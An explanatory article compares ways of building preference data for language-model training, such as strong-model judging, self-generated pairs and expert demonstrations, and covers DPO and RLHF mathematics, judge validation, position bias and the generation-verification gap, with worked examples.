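# Synthetic preference data from a strong model versus comparisons built from a model's own outputs

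## What preference data is and where comparisons come from

A language model acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent on almost any subject but doesn't teach it to write the way a given user wants. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller set of examples. One common kind is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the *chosen* response) and the other as worse (the *rejected* response). Training on such pairs pushes the model towards responses like the chosen ones and away from those like the rejected ones.

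At first, people supplied nearly all of this data. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert recounts how models took over much of the work once they were good enough, because they do it faster and far more cheaply. Someone who needs preference pairs today can have a stronger model write the responses, judge them, or both. They can also build the pairs from the outputs of the model they want to improve (the *trained model* from here on), for instance by ranking those outputs below expert-written examples.

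A researcher might want a model to write emails the way she does, keeping them short and putting the request in the first line. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave study participants a task like this in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, with prompts such as an email asking an advisor for feedback. In a preference pair for that prompt, the chosen response might be a three-line email that attaches a draft and asks whether section 4 holds up. The rejected response might open with "I hope this message finds you well" and not reach the request until the third paragraph. Both are competent emails, and a stranger could easily prefer the longer one. The short one is better only because it matches how the researcher writes.

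### From copying examples to comparing them

The simplest way to use the researcher's emails is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response. SFT uses no rejected examples, so if the model usually opens with pleasantries, training makes them less likely only indirectly, by making other openings more likely.

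SFT also needs someone to write the responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone rarely have one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In the survey's running example, two models answered a question about who the South African president is. One said Jacob Zuma. The other said Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record why, so the pair could teach a model to be accurate, to be cautious, or to write longer answers.

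To turn many such labels into something a model can train on, developers often fit a *reward model*, a model that gives a response a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

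Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the gap is 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding ten points to every email's score would not change the probabilities. A reward model trained on pairs can therefore rank two emails, but its scores do not show whether either is good.

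In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the trained model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the trained model to raise the expected score. The full objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, which is a fixed copy, usually of the model as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

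The KL term measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalize that difference. Without the penalty, the trained model can drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates. Most papers call the trained model the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

RLHF means training a separate reward model and then sampling from the trained model throughout the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. They started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is the reference model's distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy:

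$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. It depends only on the prompt, though, and the two responses in a pair share a prompt. When the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the pair and the two models alone:

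$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training averages this over all pairs. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is the default in much of the work on synthetic comparisons.

For the pair of emails to the advisor, suppose $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios and the difference inside the brackets (the margin) are 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the short email and −3 for the long one. The short email is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the long one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or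 about 0.474.

The size of each update also depends on the margin. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.38 in the example. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore have less and less effect on it. A larger $\beta$ makes this weight shrink sooner. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, leaving little to gain from moving further from the reference model.

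Two properties of this loss matter when choosing data. First, it can fall even while the chosen email becomes less probable than it was before training, because log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin as +2 and −3. Second, it doesn't measure how good either response is, so two mediocre emails make a usable pair as long as one is better than the other. This is why it can make sense to build pairs without a strong writer.

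### Who writes, and what decides the order

Papers describe their preference data as "synthetic", "self-generated" or "AI feedback", but two datasets with the same label can differ in who wrote the chosen response, who wrote the rejected response, and what determined which was better.

The order often comes from a *judge*, a person or model that decides which responses are better. *Tulu 3* (2024), a public recipe for training open models, is an example of the strong-model route. GPT-4o scores a pool of responses from the Tülu models and other instruction-tuned models. The judge need not have written any of the responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the labelling model read pairs of responses from existing datasets and supplied preferences in place of the human ones.

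A judge can also evaluate responses written by the model being trained. In the reinforcement-learning stage of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the model writes two responses to a prompt designed to elicit harm, and a model then chooses the one that better satisfies a written principle. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model to write several responses and score each out of five, then pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

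Other methods label responses by who wrote them instead of using a judge. The expert's demonstration is the chosen response, and the model's own output for the same prompt is the rejected one. DITTO, introduced by Shaikh and colleagues, does this with a handful of demonstrations from one person. SPIN, introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, does it with an entire SFT dataset.

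Comparisons can also come from a known ranking of two models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used the response of a 3-billion-parameter model as chosen and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as rejected, on the grounds that the larger model is usually better.

| Method | Who writes the chosen response | Who writes the rejected response | What decides the order |
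|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF as Rafailov and colleagues outline it | Trained model after SFT | Trained model after SFT | Human judges |
| *Tulu 3* | A pool of other models and Tülu models | The same pool | GPT-4o's scores |
| RLAIF, Lee and colleagues | Whoever wrote it for an existing dataset | Whoever wrote it for an existing dataset | A language model as judge |
| Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues | Trained model | Trained model | A model applying a written principle |
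| Self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues | Trained model | Trained model | The trained model's own scores |
| SPIN, Chen and colleagues | Author of the SFT dataset | Trained model | Origin of the response |
| DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues | The expert; in some pairs, a later version of the trained model | Trained model, current or earlier version | Origin of the response |
| Weak over weaker, Geng and colleagues | A small model | An even smaller model | Known ranking, by model size |
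| Own over weaker, Geng and colleagues | Trained model | A smaller model of the same family | Known ranking, by model size |

The kind of mistake to expect depends on the last column. A judge reads each pair and can misjudge it, perhaps because it favors long emails. A rule based on origin or model size labels pairs without reading them, so it will be wrong on some pairs even if it is reliable on average. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the smaller model's responses will be better than the larger model's, and they treat the resulting labels as noisy. In the email task, the rule will rank even a message the researcher typed in a hurry on her phone above everything the model wrote.

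A "demonstration" in the table can also come from a model. Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as learning to tell the model's responses from human ones, with no need for a more advanced model. Yet the dataset in their experiments, UltraChat200k, consists of dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models produced. As tested, SPIN ranked a stronger model's responses above a 7-billion-parameter model's own. It is reasonable to assume that the stronger model's responses are better, but the experiments don't provide evidence about human experts or an example of doing without a strong model.

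A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the current version of the model being trained, and *off-policy* if it comes from another model, a person or a much earlier version of the same model. The terms apply to each response separately, regardless of who judges it, so in a pair made up of the researcher's email and the model's latest draft, only the draft is on-policy. A draft sampled before training began becomes off-policy as the model changes, which is why Chen and colleagues sample new responses every round.

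DPO can train on either kind of data, but its reference model should ideally be the model that produced the responses. When that model is unavailable, as with some public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, to reduce the mismatch between it and the model that produced the data.

### What the model has to be good at beforehand

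Shaikh and colleagues claim that, unlike synthetic data generation, their method for building pairs, DITTO, "does not require a model that performs well at the given task a priori". In the email case, for example, the researcher's own emails supply the chosen responses, and the model only has to supply worse ones, which a model that is bad at the task will do easily.

The strength of this claim depends on what "performs well" means. It could mean writing good responses, recognising good responses, or following instructions well enough to attempt the task. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may be unable to write a convincing email in the researcher's style but still be able to tell which of two emails is hers.

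Shaikh and colleagues contrast DITTO with synthetic data, citing the work of Lee and colleagues as an example. In that work, the labelling model only had to recognise the better response, and it did not have to be a strong model. In a summarisation test, a judge the same size as the trained model was enough to improve on SFT. DITTO therefore removes the need for a competent judge, but Lee and colleagues' method never needed a competent writer. The contrast is stronger with a recipe like *Tulu 3*, which depends on other models to write responses and on GPT-4o to score them.

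Personal style is probably the most favourable case for building comparisons from a model's own outputs. A judge that has never seen a researcher's emails has no basis for preferring a short draft to a long one, however capable it is in general. A developer can partly fix this by showing the judge some of her emails. Shaikh and colleagues did something very similar in their evaluation, showing GPT-4 a genuine text by an author and asking which of two generated texts resembled it more. If GPT-4 can do that reliably enough to measure the results, it might also be able to label the training pairs.

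Of DITTO's requirements, a model that already follows instructions seems the hardest to do without. Shaikh and colleagues started with a version of Mistral 7B that already did, and they suspect this is a necessary "starting point" because a few demonstrations cannot teach a model both to follow prompts in general and to write in one person's style. They have some evidence, since prompting or fine-tuning the base version of Mistral, which lacks instruction training, did very badly against DITTO. That comparison did not include DITTO run from the base model, so the suspicion is plausible but untested. Bai and colleagues also began with a model that people had already trained to be helpful.

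Methods in which the model being trained judges its own responses require the most of that model. Yuan and colleagues say that theirs must be able both to respond well and to evaluate responses. Lambert argues that synthetic data only worked at this stage of training once GPT-4-class models arrived, and that Llama 2 was not reliable enough to generate or supervise it. Yet Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on its own scores, after fine-tuning it on human-written responses and examples of scoring, and report that it followed instructions better after each round. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to whether it can write or judge the responses that a particular task needs.

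## Checking how well the model already does the task

A few hundred labelled responses are a better guide to a model's ability than its reputation. Before choosing a method, a developer can measure how often the model's responses are acceptable, how much responses to the same prompt vary in quality, how often the intended judge agrees with an expert, and how reliably the model follows the task's instructions. The prompts should come from the real task. They should also stay out of the training data so that the developer can reuse them after training to see whether it helped.

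### Sampling from the model

For the email task, the researcher would collect some prompts, draw drafts for each from the model, and mark whether she would send each one. The share she would send is the acceptance rate, $p$. She should use the same sampling settings that will produce the training data. A model that always picks its most probable next word writes the same draft every time, so she would have nothing to compare.

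Small samples give only a rough estimate of the true rate. If she would send 5 of 100 drafts, each for a different prompt, the true rate could be between about 2% and 11% (ranges here are at 95% confidence). If she would send none of 20, the rate could still be as high as 14%.

Extra drafts for the same prompt add less information than drafts for new prompts, because drafts for the same prompt tend to be similarly good or bad, depending on how hard the prompt is. The usual correction divides the number of labels by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of drafts per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels for the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.5, then 400 labels are equivalent to about 89 independent ones when spread over 50 prompts with eight drafts each, and about 267 when spread over 200 prompts with two drafts each.

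Two drafts per prompt are also enough to measure variation, which is the share of prompts where she would send one draft but not the other. With more drafts, she can count the pairs that contain one good draft and one bad one. If 2 of 8 drafts are acceptable, that is 12 of the 28 possible pairs. The average acceptance rate can't replace this count. A model that always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the other half averages 50%, but none of its prompts yields a useful pair.

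When there are too many prompts for a person to label, a reward model can estimate the variation. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) drew five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to estimate the probability that one response beats the other in each pair, and computed the variance of those probabilities. The variance is 0 when the reward model rates every pair as evenly matched and approaches 0.25 when it is nearly certain about all of them. They also proved that, when the probabilities come from the trained model's own implied preferences, a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. The bound has extra error terms when the probabilities come from an outside reward model. In either case, a prompt with little variance can hardly change the model, but high variance doesn't guarantee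 an improvement.

Selecting prompts this way helped modestly. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the half of the UltraFeedback dataset with the highest variance, its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 36.2%, compared with 34.9% for a random half. In a separate experiment with the dataset's original labels, the top tenth of prompts gave 34.3% and the full dataset 32.5%. Both gains are under two percentage points, so the main benefit is probably having fewer pairs to label. The approach also depends on a reward model that can score the quality of responses accurately for the task at hand.

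### Testing the judge

To test a judge, an expert labels a set of pairs, and the judge labels the same pairs without seeing the expert's choices. The test pairs should resemble the ones the judge will label for training. If the judge will have to choose between two of the model's drafts, a test that pairs the researcher's emails with the model's drafts would probably be too easy. The judge should also label each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever response comes first.

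Published checks of this kind are often small. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI models, used 90 items. Its judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. With so few items, the judge's figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the check can't show whether the judge is worse than a person. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, used 300 items and found its judge 92.67% accurate, give or take about three points.

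Comparing the judge with a second expert is useful because experts disagree too, but a judge can match an expert's agreement rate and still make different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of those blind. On the hardest label, which had four categories, kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Although the two kappas were close, the judge matched the experts on only 44.9% of the responses where both experts agreed. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%. A developer should therefore check the judge separately on responses where the experts agree.

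Judges that score each response have a related problem. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale matched the experts' score exactly on 66.7% of examples and came within one level on 98.5%. Errors of one level hardly matter for an average over a whole benchmark, but in a preference pair they can erase or reverse the order of two responses that are one level apart.

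High agreement is least informative when nearly all the labels are already right. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find the faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. The models agreed with the human majority on about 94–95% of pairs. But a panel of three models flagged only 1.7% of pairs, although 5.5% were faulty, so even if every flag was right, the panel missed more than two thirds of the faults. The same could happen with expert demonstrations. If the researcher's email is better in 95% of pairs, a judge that always picks hers will be 95% accurate but catch no false labels. The developer needs a separate accuracy figure for the pairs in which the expert preferred the model's draft.

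Some judging systems combine several decisions, such as separate verdicts on tone and length, into one label. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checks the final labels against human raters, because the decisions can be combined incorrectly even when most of them are correct. For preference data, the final label is the ranking of the two responses.

### Testing whether the model follows instructions

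A draft can fail because the researcher would never write that way, or because the model didn't follow her instructions and produced, say, three alternative emails with a commentary. To tell these failures apart, she can list the explicit requirements, such as a single email under 100 words with no text around it. A short program can check most of them, which makes it practical to test thousands of responses. She can then grade a smaller set twice, once strictly and once ignoring format failures. If the lenient score is much higher, the model can often produce the right content but doesn't present it as asked.

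Without this check, a developer may mistake better formatting for better ability. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-1.5 models filter their own solutions to school maths problems, then trained the models on what remained. After one round, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models had improved by more than the filtering could explain. The extra gain came from putting answers in the required format, and the difference between scores under strict and lenient grading disappeared.

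If most failures are format errors, most preference pairs will teach format and few will teach the quality the developer cares about. A clearer prompt or ordinary fine-tuning will probably fix the problem with less work.

### How many pairs carry information

These measurements matter because a model's success rate affects how often two of its responses differ in quality. Suppose each response is either acceptable or not, and is acceptable with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Two responses then differ in quality with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.095 when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95. If the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, a judge will therefore see few pairs in which one response is better.

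Now suppose that the judge orders a pair correctly with probability $q$ when the responses differ. Some of its labels will be wrong and will cancel out some of the right ones. The net signal, as a share of all pairs, is

$$(2q - 1) \cdot 2p(1-p)$$

| Acceptance rate $p$ | Chance that two samples differ | Net signal if $q = 0.9$ | Net signal if $q = 0.7$ | Chance that eight samples include both a good and a bad one |
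|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.038 | 34% |
| 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.128 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.038 | 34% |

Testing the judge on more pairs is worthwhile because any error in estimating $q$ doubles in the factor $2q - 1$. If the judge agrees with the expert on 80 of 100 pairs, $q$ could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.87, so the factor could be from 0.42 to 0.73. If it agrees on 320 of 400, the range for the factor narrows to about 0.52–0.67.

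Drawing more samples helps when good ones are rare. At $p = 0.05$, eight samples include a good one about 34% of the time, and raising this to 90% takes 45 samples. But the judge still has to identify the good one. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good samples and 20% of bad ones. If 5 out of 100 samples are good, it will accept 4 good samples and 19 bad ones, so only 17% of what it accepts is good. If 50 out of 100 are good, 80% of what it accepts is good.

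How the judge labels the other pairs also matters. At $p = 0.05$, about 90% of pairs contain two bad drafts. If the judge picks between them at random, the labels roughly cancel out. If it tends to prefer the longer draft, the model learns from these pairs to write longer emails, and they outnumber the informative pairs by about nine to one. Leaving out pairs that the judge rates as nearly equal reduces this risk.

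These assumptions don't hold on real tasks. Quality has degrees, so two emails that the researcher wouldn't send can still make a useful pair. Judges also tend to be less reliable on close pairs than on obvious ones. And $p$ varies from prompt to prompt, so calculating the share of informative pairs from the average $p$ overstates it by twice the variance of $p$. It's better to count differing pairs directly.

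### What a demonstration changes

When the chosen response is an expert demonstration, the model doesn't need to produce an acceptable response itself. If all demonstrations are acceptable, a pair is informative whenever the model's response is unacceptable, which happens with probability $1 - p$. At $p = 0.05$ this is 0.95, ten times the probability for a pair of the model's own samples.

Expert demonstrations are not always acceptable, though. If a demonstration is acceptable with probability $e$, then a share $e(1-p)$ of pairs have the right order and a share $(1-e)p$ have the wrong one, so the net signal is $e - p$. For $e = 0.9$, this is 0.85 when $p = 0.05$, 0.4 when $p = 0.5$ and zero when $p = 0.9$. Above $p = 0.9$ it is negative, and training pushes the model towards the worse responses. On these assumptions, demonstrations with $e = 0.9$ are more informative than a judge with $q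 = 0.9$ when $p$ is below 0.5, equally informative at 0.5 and less informative above it.

The label is false whenever the model's response is better than the expert's, even if both are acceptable. The developer can estimate how often this happens by having someone compare demonstrations and model responses without knowing which is which. In the email task, the judge should be the researcher herself, some weeks after writing her emails, or a colleague who knows her style. The comparison is worth repeating during training, because these false labels will become more common as the model improves.

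### The generation-verification gap

When the model is to judge its own responses, there is a more direct test. Song and colleagues measure how much the average quality of a model's responses rises when a verifier filters or reweights them, and they call this the *generation-verification gap*. Let $u(x, y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the responses that model $f$ writes. A verifier $g$ gives each response a score $\hat{u}_g(x, y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The reweighted distribution and the gap are

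$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w\big(\hat{u}_g(x, y)\big), \qquad \mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The judge that accepts 80% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones would produce a gap of 0.30 at $p = 0.5$, but only 0.12 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.04 at $p = 0.95$. Since a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which is the improvement on each prompt divided by the distance between the model's average quality and the best possible quality, averaged over prompts.

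The gap measures the filtered data before any training. If training reproduces that data's quality to within some error, the model improves by at least the gap minus that error. Measuring the gap therefore separates the value of the model's judgements from side effects of training, such as the improvement in format.

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 responses per prompt and then judged them. In one version, the score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score, and in a third, it compared responses in a knockout tournament.

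On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gaps were mostly a few percentage points. Qwen-1.5 72B was right 74.6% of the time, and keeping only the solutions it scored 8 or more out of 10 added 2.5 points. The relative gap tended to grow with the computing power used in the model's initial training. In the Qwen-1.5 family, it rose from about zero for the smallest model to 15% for the largest, with a dip in the middle. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. The relative gap also didn't grow consistently in models with instruction training, which are the more common starting point for preference tuning, so a developer can't infer the gap from a model's size alone.

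The paper's figures don't fully support its claim that small models cannot improve themselves. At one of the thresholds tested, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gained 3.4 points for Qwen-2 0.5B and 2.2 for Llama-2 7B. The same models gained less than one point when they wrote out their reasoning before judging. For larger models, written reasoning was the more dependable method. Both the model and the way it judges therefore need testing.

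The gap was close to zero on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it. Filtering should help more on small sudoku puzzles, since a solution is much easier to check than to find. But only a few of the largest models benefited, so checking may still be too hard for a particular model even when it is easy in principle. Filtering took Qwen-2 72B from 9% to about 26%, while Llama-3 70B got slightly worse.

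Repeating the process brought quickly diminishing returns. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes, so a gap measured before the first round is a poor guide to the third. The responses also became less diverse. The model became more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few samples, but less likely to do so in many. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also links the plateau to this loss of diversity. When Song and colleagues filtered with the true answers instead, diversity did not fall, which suggests that the model had been converging on wrong answers that it accepted as right.

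### Later tests

Newer models may gain less from judging themselves. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Measuring it takes one round of checking, and it predicted well how much models improved when they resampled until the verifier accepted an answer. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier of a different family. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, probably because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This would also explain the difference from Song and colleagues' results, which came from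 older models.

Accuracy alone can mislead here too. A model that is right 95% of the time and accepts all its answers is a 95% accurate verifier with no gain. But verifier gain can also overstate how useful a verifier is for building preference pairs. If a verifier accepts every answer on easy prompts and none on hard ones, the accepted answers will be better than average even though the verifier can't tell two answers to the same prompt apart. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so a developer should compute the gain within each prompt.

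A model that performs a task well may not judge it well. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not improve its ability to check its own solutions, whereas training it to check them did improve its solving. Model size and task difficulty also matter. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model failed to improve from its own feedback and often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. The paper notes that others have improved models of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, so there is no general minimum size. In the same paper, a 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to get better at logic puzzles with two or three characters but not at those with six to eight, so the test prompts need to be as hard as the real ones.

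In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) report findings that complicate the result from Natural Questions. They taught invented facts to eight models from four families and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could recall it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged recognition less than recall. The gap between the two usually closed once a model had seen a fact often enough. Existing models showed a similar pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If those judgements are independent, then given one correct and one wrong score, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time.

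Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because their models had already seen the facts often enough. That can't be the whole explanation, since even Qwen-2 72B got more than half of the answers wrong. Davidson and colleagues also gave the models a correct answer to recognise, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to find one among their own samples, alongside wrong answers they already considered plausible. Song and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a developer who wants a model to rank its own factual answers. Davidson and colleagues' result is more encouraging if an expert or another model supplies the correct answer.

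A judge may also keep accepting outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of a fact, the models began to produce the new answer but continued to accept the old one. If the right answers in a task change over time, the pairs for testing the judge should include some that pair a current answer with an outdated one.

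## Generating and judging comparisons with a strong model

If a model rarely writes acceptable responses, or can't tell good ones from bad ones, a stronger model can write and judge them instead. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected prompts, had several models respond to each one, asked GPT-4 to score the responses, and released the scores for others to turn into pairs. Other open projects later adopted this procedure, and *Tulu 3* adapted it a year later on a larger scale.

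### Prompts and responses

Cui and colleagues drew 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including questions with false premises and requests users sent to ChatGPT. *Tulu 3* combined prompts from its SFT stage with new ones, such as real chatbot conversations and requests with added constraints. Its final mix contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

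New prompts seem to help more than extra pairs for the same prompts. When the Tülu developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing more of the responses to each prompt, the average benchmark score barely changed, but adding distinct prompts did help. In the email task, the researcher would probably gain more from writing another 50 prompts than from pairing more drafts for the prompts she has.

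*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later family of open models, reports that DPO results don't improve steadily with more data, so its developers tuned the size of the dataset. It also reports that adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding. A model learns from the differences between the two responses in a pair, and responses to a coding prompt don't necessarily differ in the quality of the code.

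For each prompt, Cui and colleagues collected responses from four models picked at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. They deliberately included models of different sizes from the same family. When strong and weak models share a style, style is a less reliable clue to quality. If only the best model used bullet points, for example, the trained model could learn that bullet points are good in themselves. *Tulu 3* used a newer pool and added some responses from the model it was training.

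### The judging instruction

GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The instruction defined each score and required a reason with each rating. GPT-4 received all four responses at once so that it would apply the same standard to each. *Tulu 3* kept the four aspects and the scale but used GPT-4o.

Cui and colleagues compared scoring each aspect separately with asking for one overall score. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, a reward model trained on the separate scores predicted human choices 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for one trained on overall scores. On three other datasets, the two differed by about one point or less. GPT-4 gave the overall scores one response at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from separating the aspects or from seeing the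 responses together.

Averaging the four aspects can also shrink an important difference between responses. Most drafts of an email to an advisor will score the same on honesty and truthfulness. A draft that scores one point higher on helpfulness and the same on everything else has an average only 0.25 higher. A developer can drop the aspects that don't vary, or replace them with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert describes rubrics that separate strict rules from softer principles. For the email, "under 100 words" would be a rule and "makes the request easy to answer" would be a principle.

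Lee and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2 L, the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, agreed with human labels under different instructions. On summaries, a basic instruction gave 76.1% agreement, and a detailed one that also asked for reasoning gave 78.0%. When the detailed instruction didn't ask for reasoning, adding eight examples cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. On harmlessness, however, two examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. Averaging over 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement, to 72.8% in the worst case. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so these rankings may not apply to current judges. But the best instruction varied by task, so it's worth trying several on pairs that an expert has labelled.

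### Judging in both orders

A judge may favour a response because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models each pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. The largest model picked the same position both times, and so preferred a different summary each time, on 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for the middle-sized model and 56% for the smallest. In these cases the largest model nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the one shown second, so a developer can't correct for the bias without measuring its direction.

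To correct for this bias, they averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders. If a judge gives the short email a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%. After averaging, the smallest model agreed with human labels 62.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% and 78.0% for the larger models. It therefore had a weak but real ability to judge, which its bias had hidden. Measured only by how often it contradicted itself, it looked useless, since a judge that tossed a coin would contradict itself on half of all pairs.

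A developer can also discard the pairs on which the judge's answers are inconsistent. This would keep 82% of the largest model's labels but only 44% of the smallest's. Discarding makes more sense for standard DPO, which treats a 51% preference the same as a 99% one. Averaging suits a reward model, which can be trained directly on the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did.

### Turning scores into pairs

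*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the version of UltraFeedback most developers use for DPO pairs the highest-scoring response, as the chosen one, with a rejected response picked at random from the other three. *Tulu 3* built its pairs in much the same way, using the average of each response's four scores.

Another option is to always reject the lowest-scoring response. If the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed and the judge ranks four of them correctly, the best is on average 1.37 standard deviations better than a random one of the others and 2.06 better than the worst. The larger gap makes an imperfect judge less likely to mislabel the pair. But choosing the rejected response at random includes closer comparisons, which may teach finer distinctions.

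The *Olmo 3* results favour a larger gap between chosen and rejected responses. Its developers first updated the older recipe by using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the responses. This brought no gain over their previous dataset and even hurt performance. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, which left little difference between chosen and rejected. They then included responses from weaker models in every set and always used the worst response as the rejected one. They describe these changes as critical. A stronger judge and stronger writers can therefore produce less useful data if nobody checks how much the responses differ.

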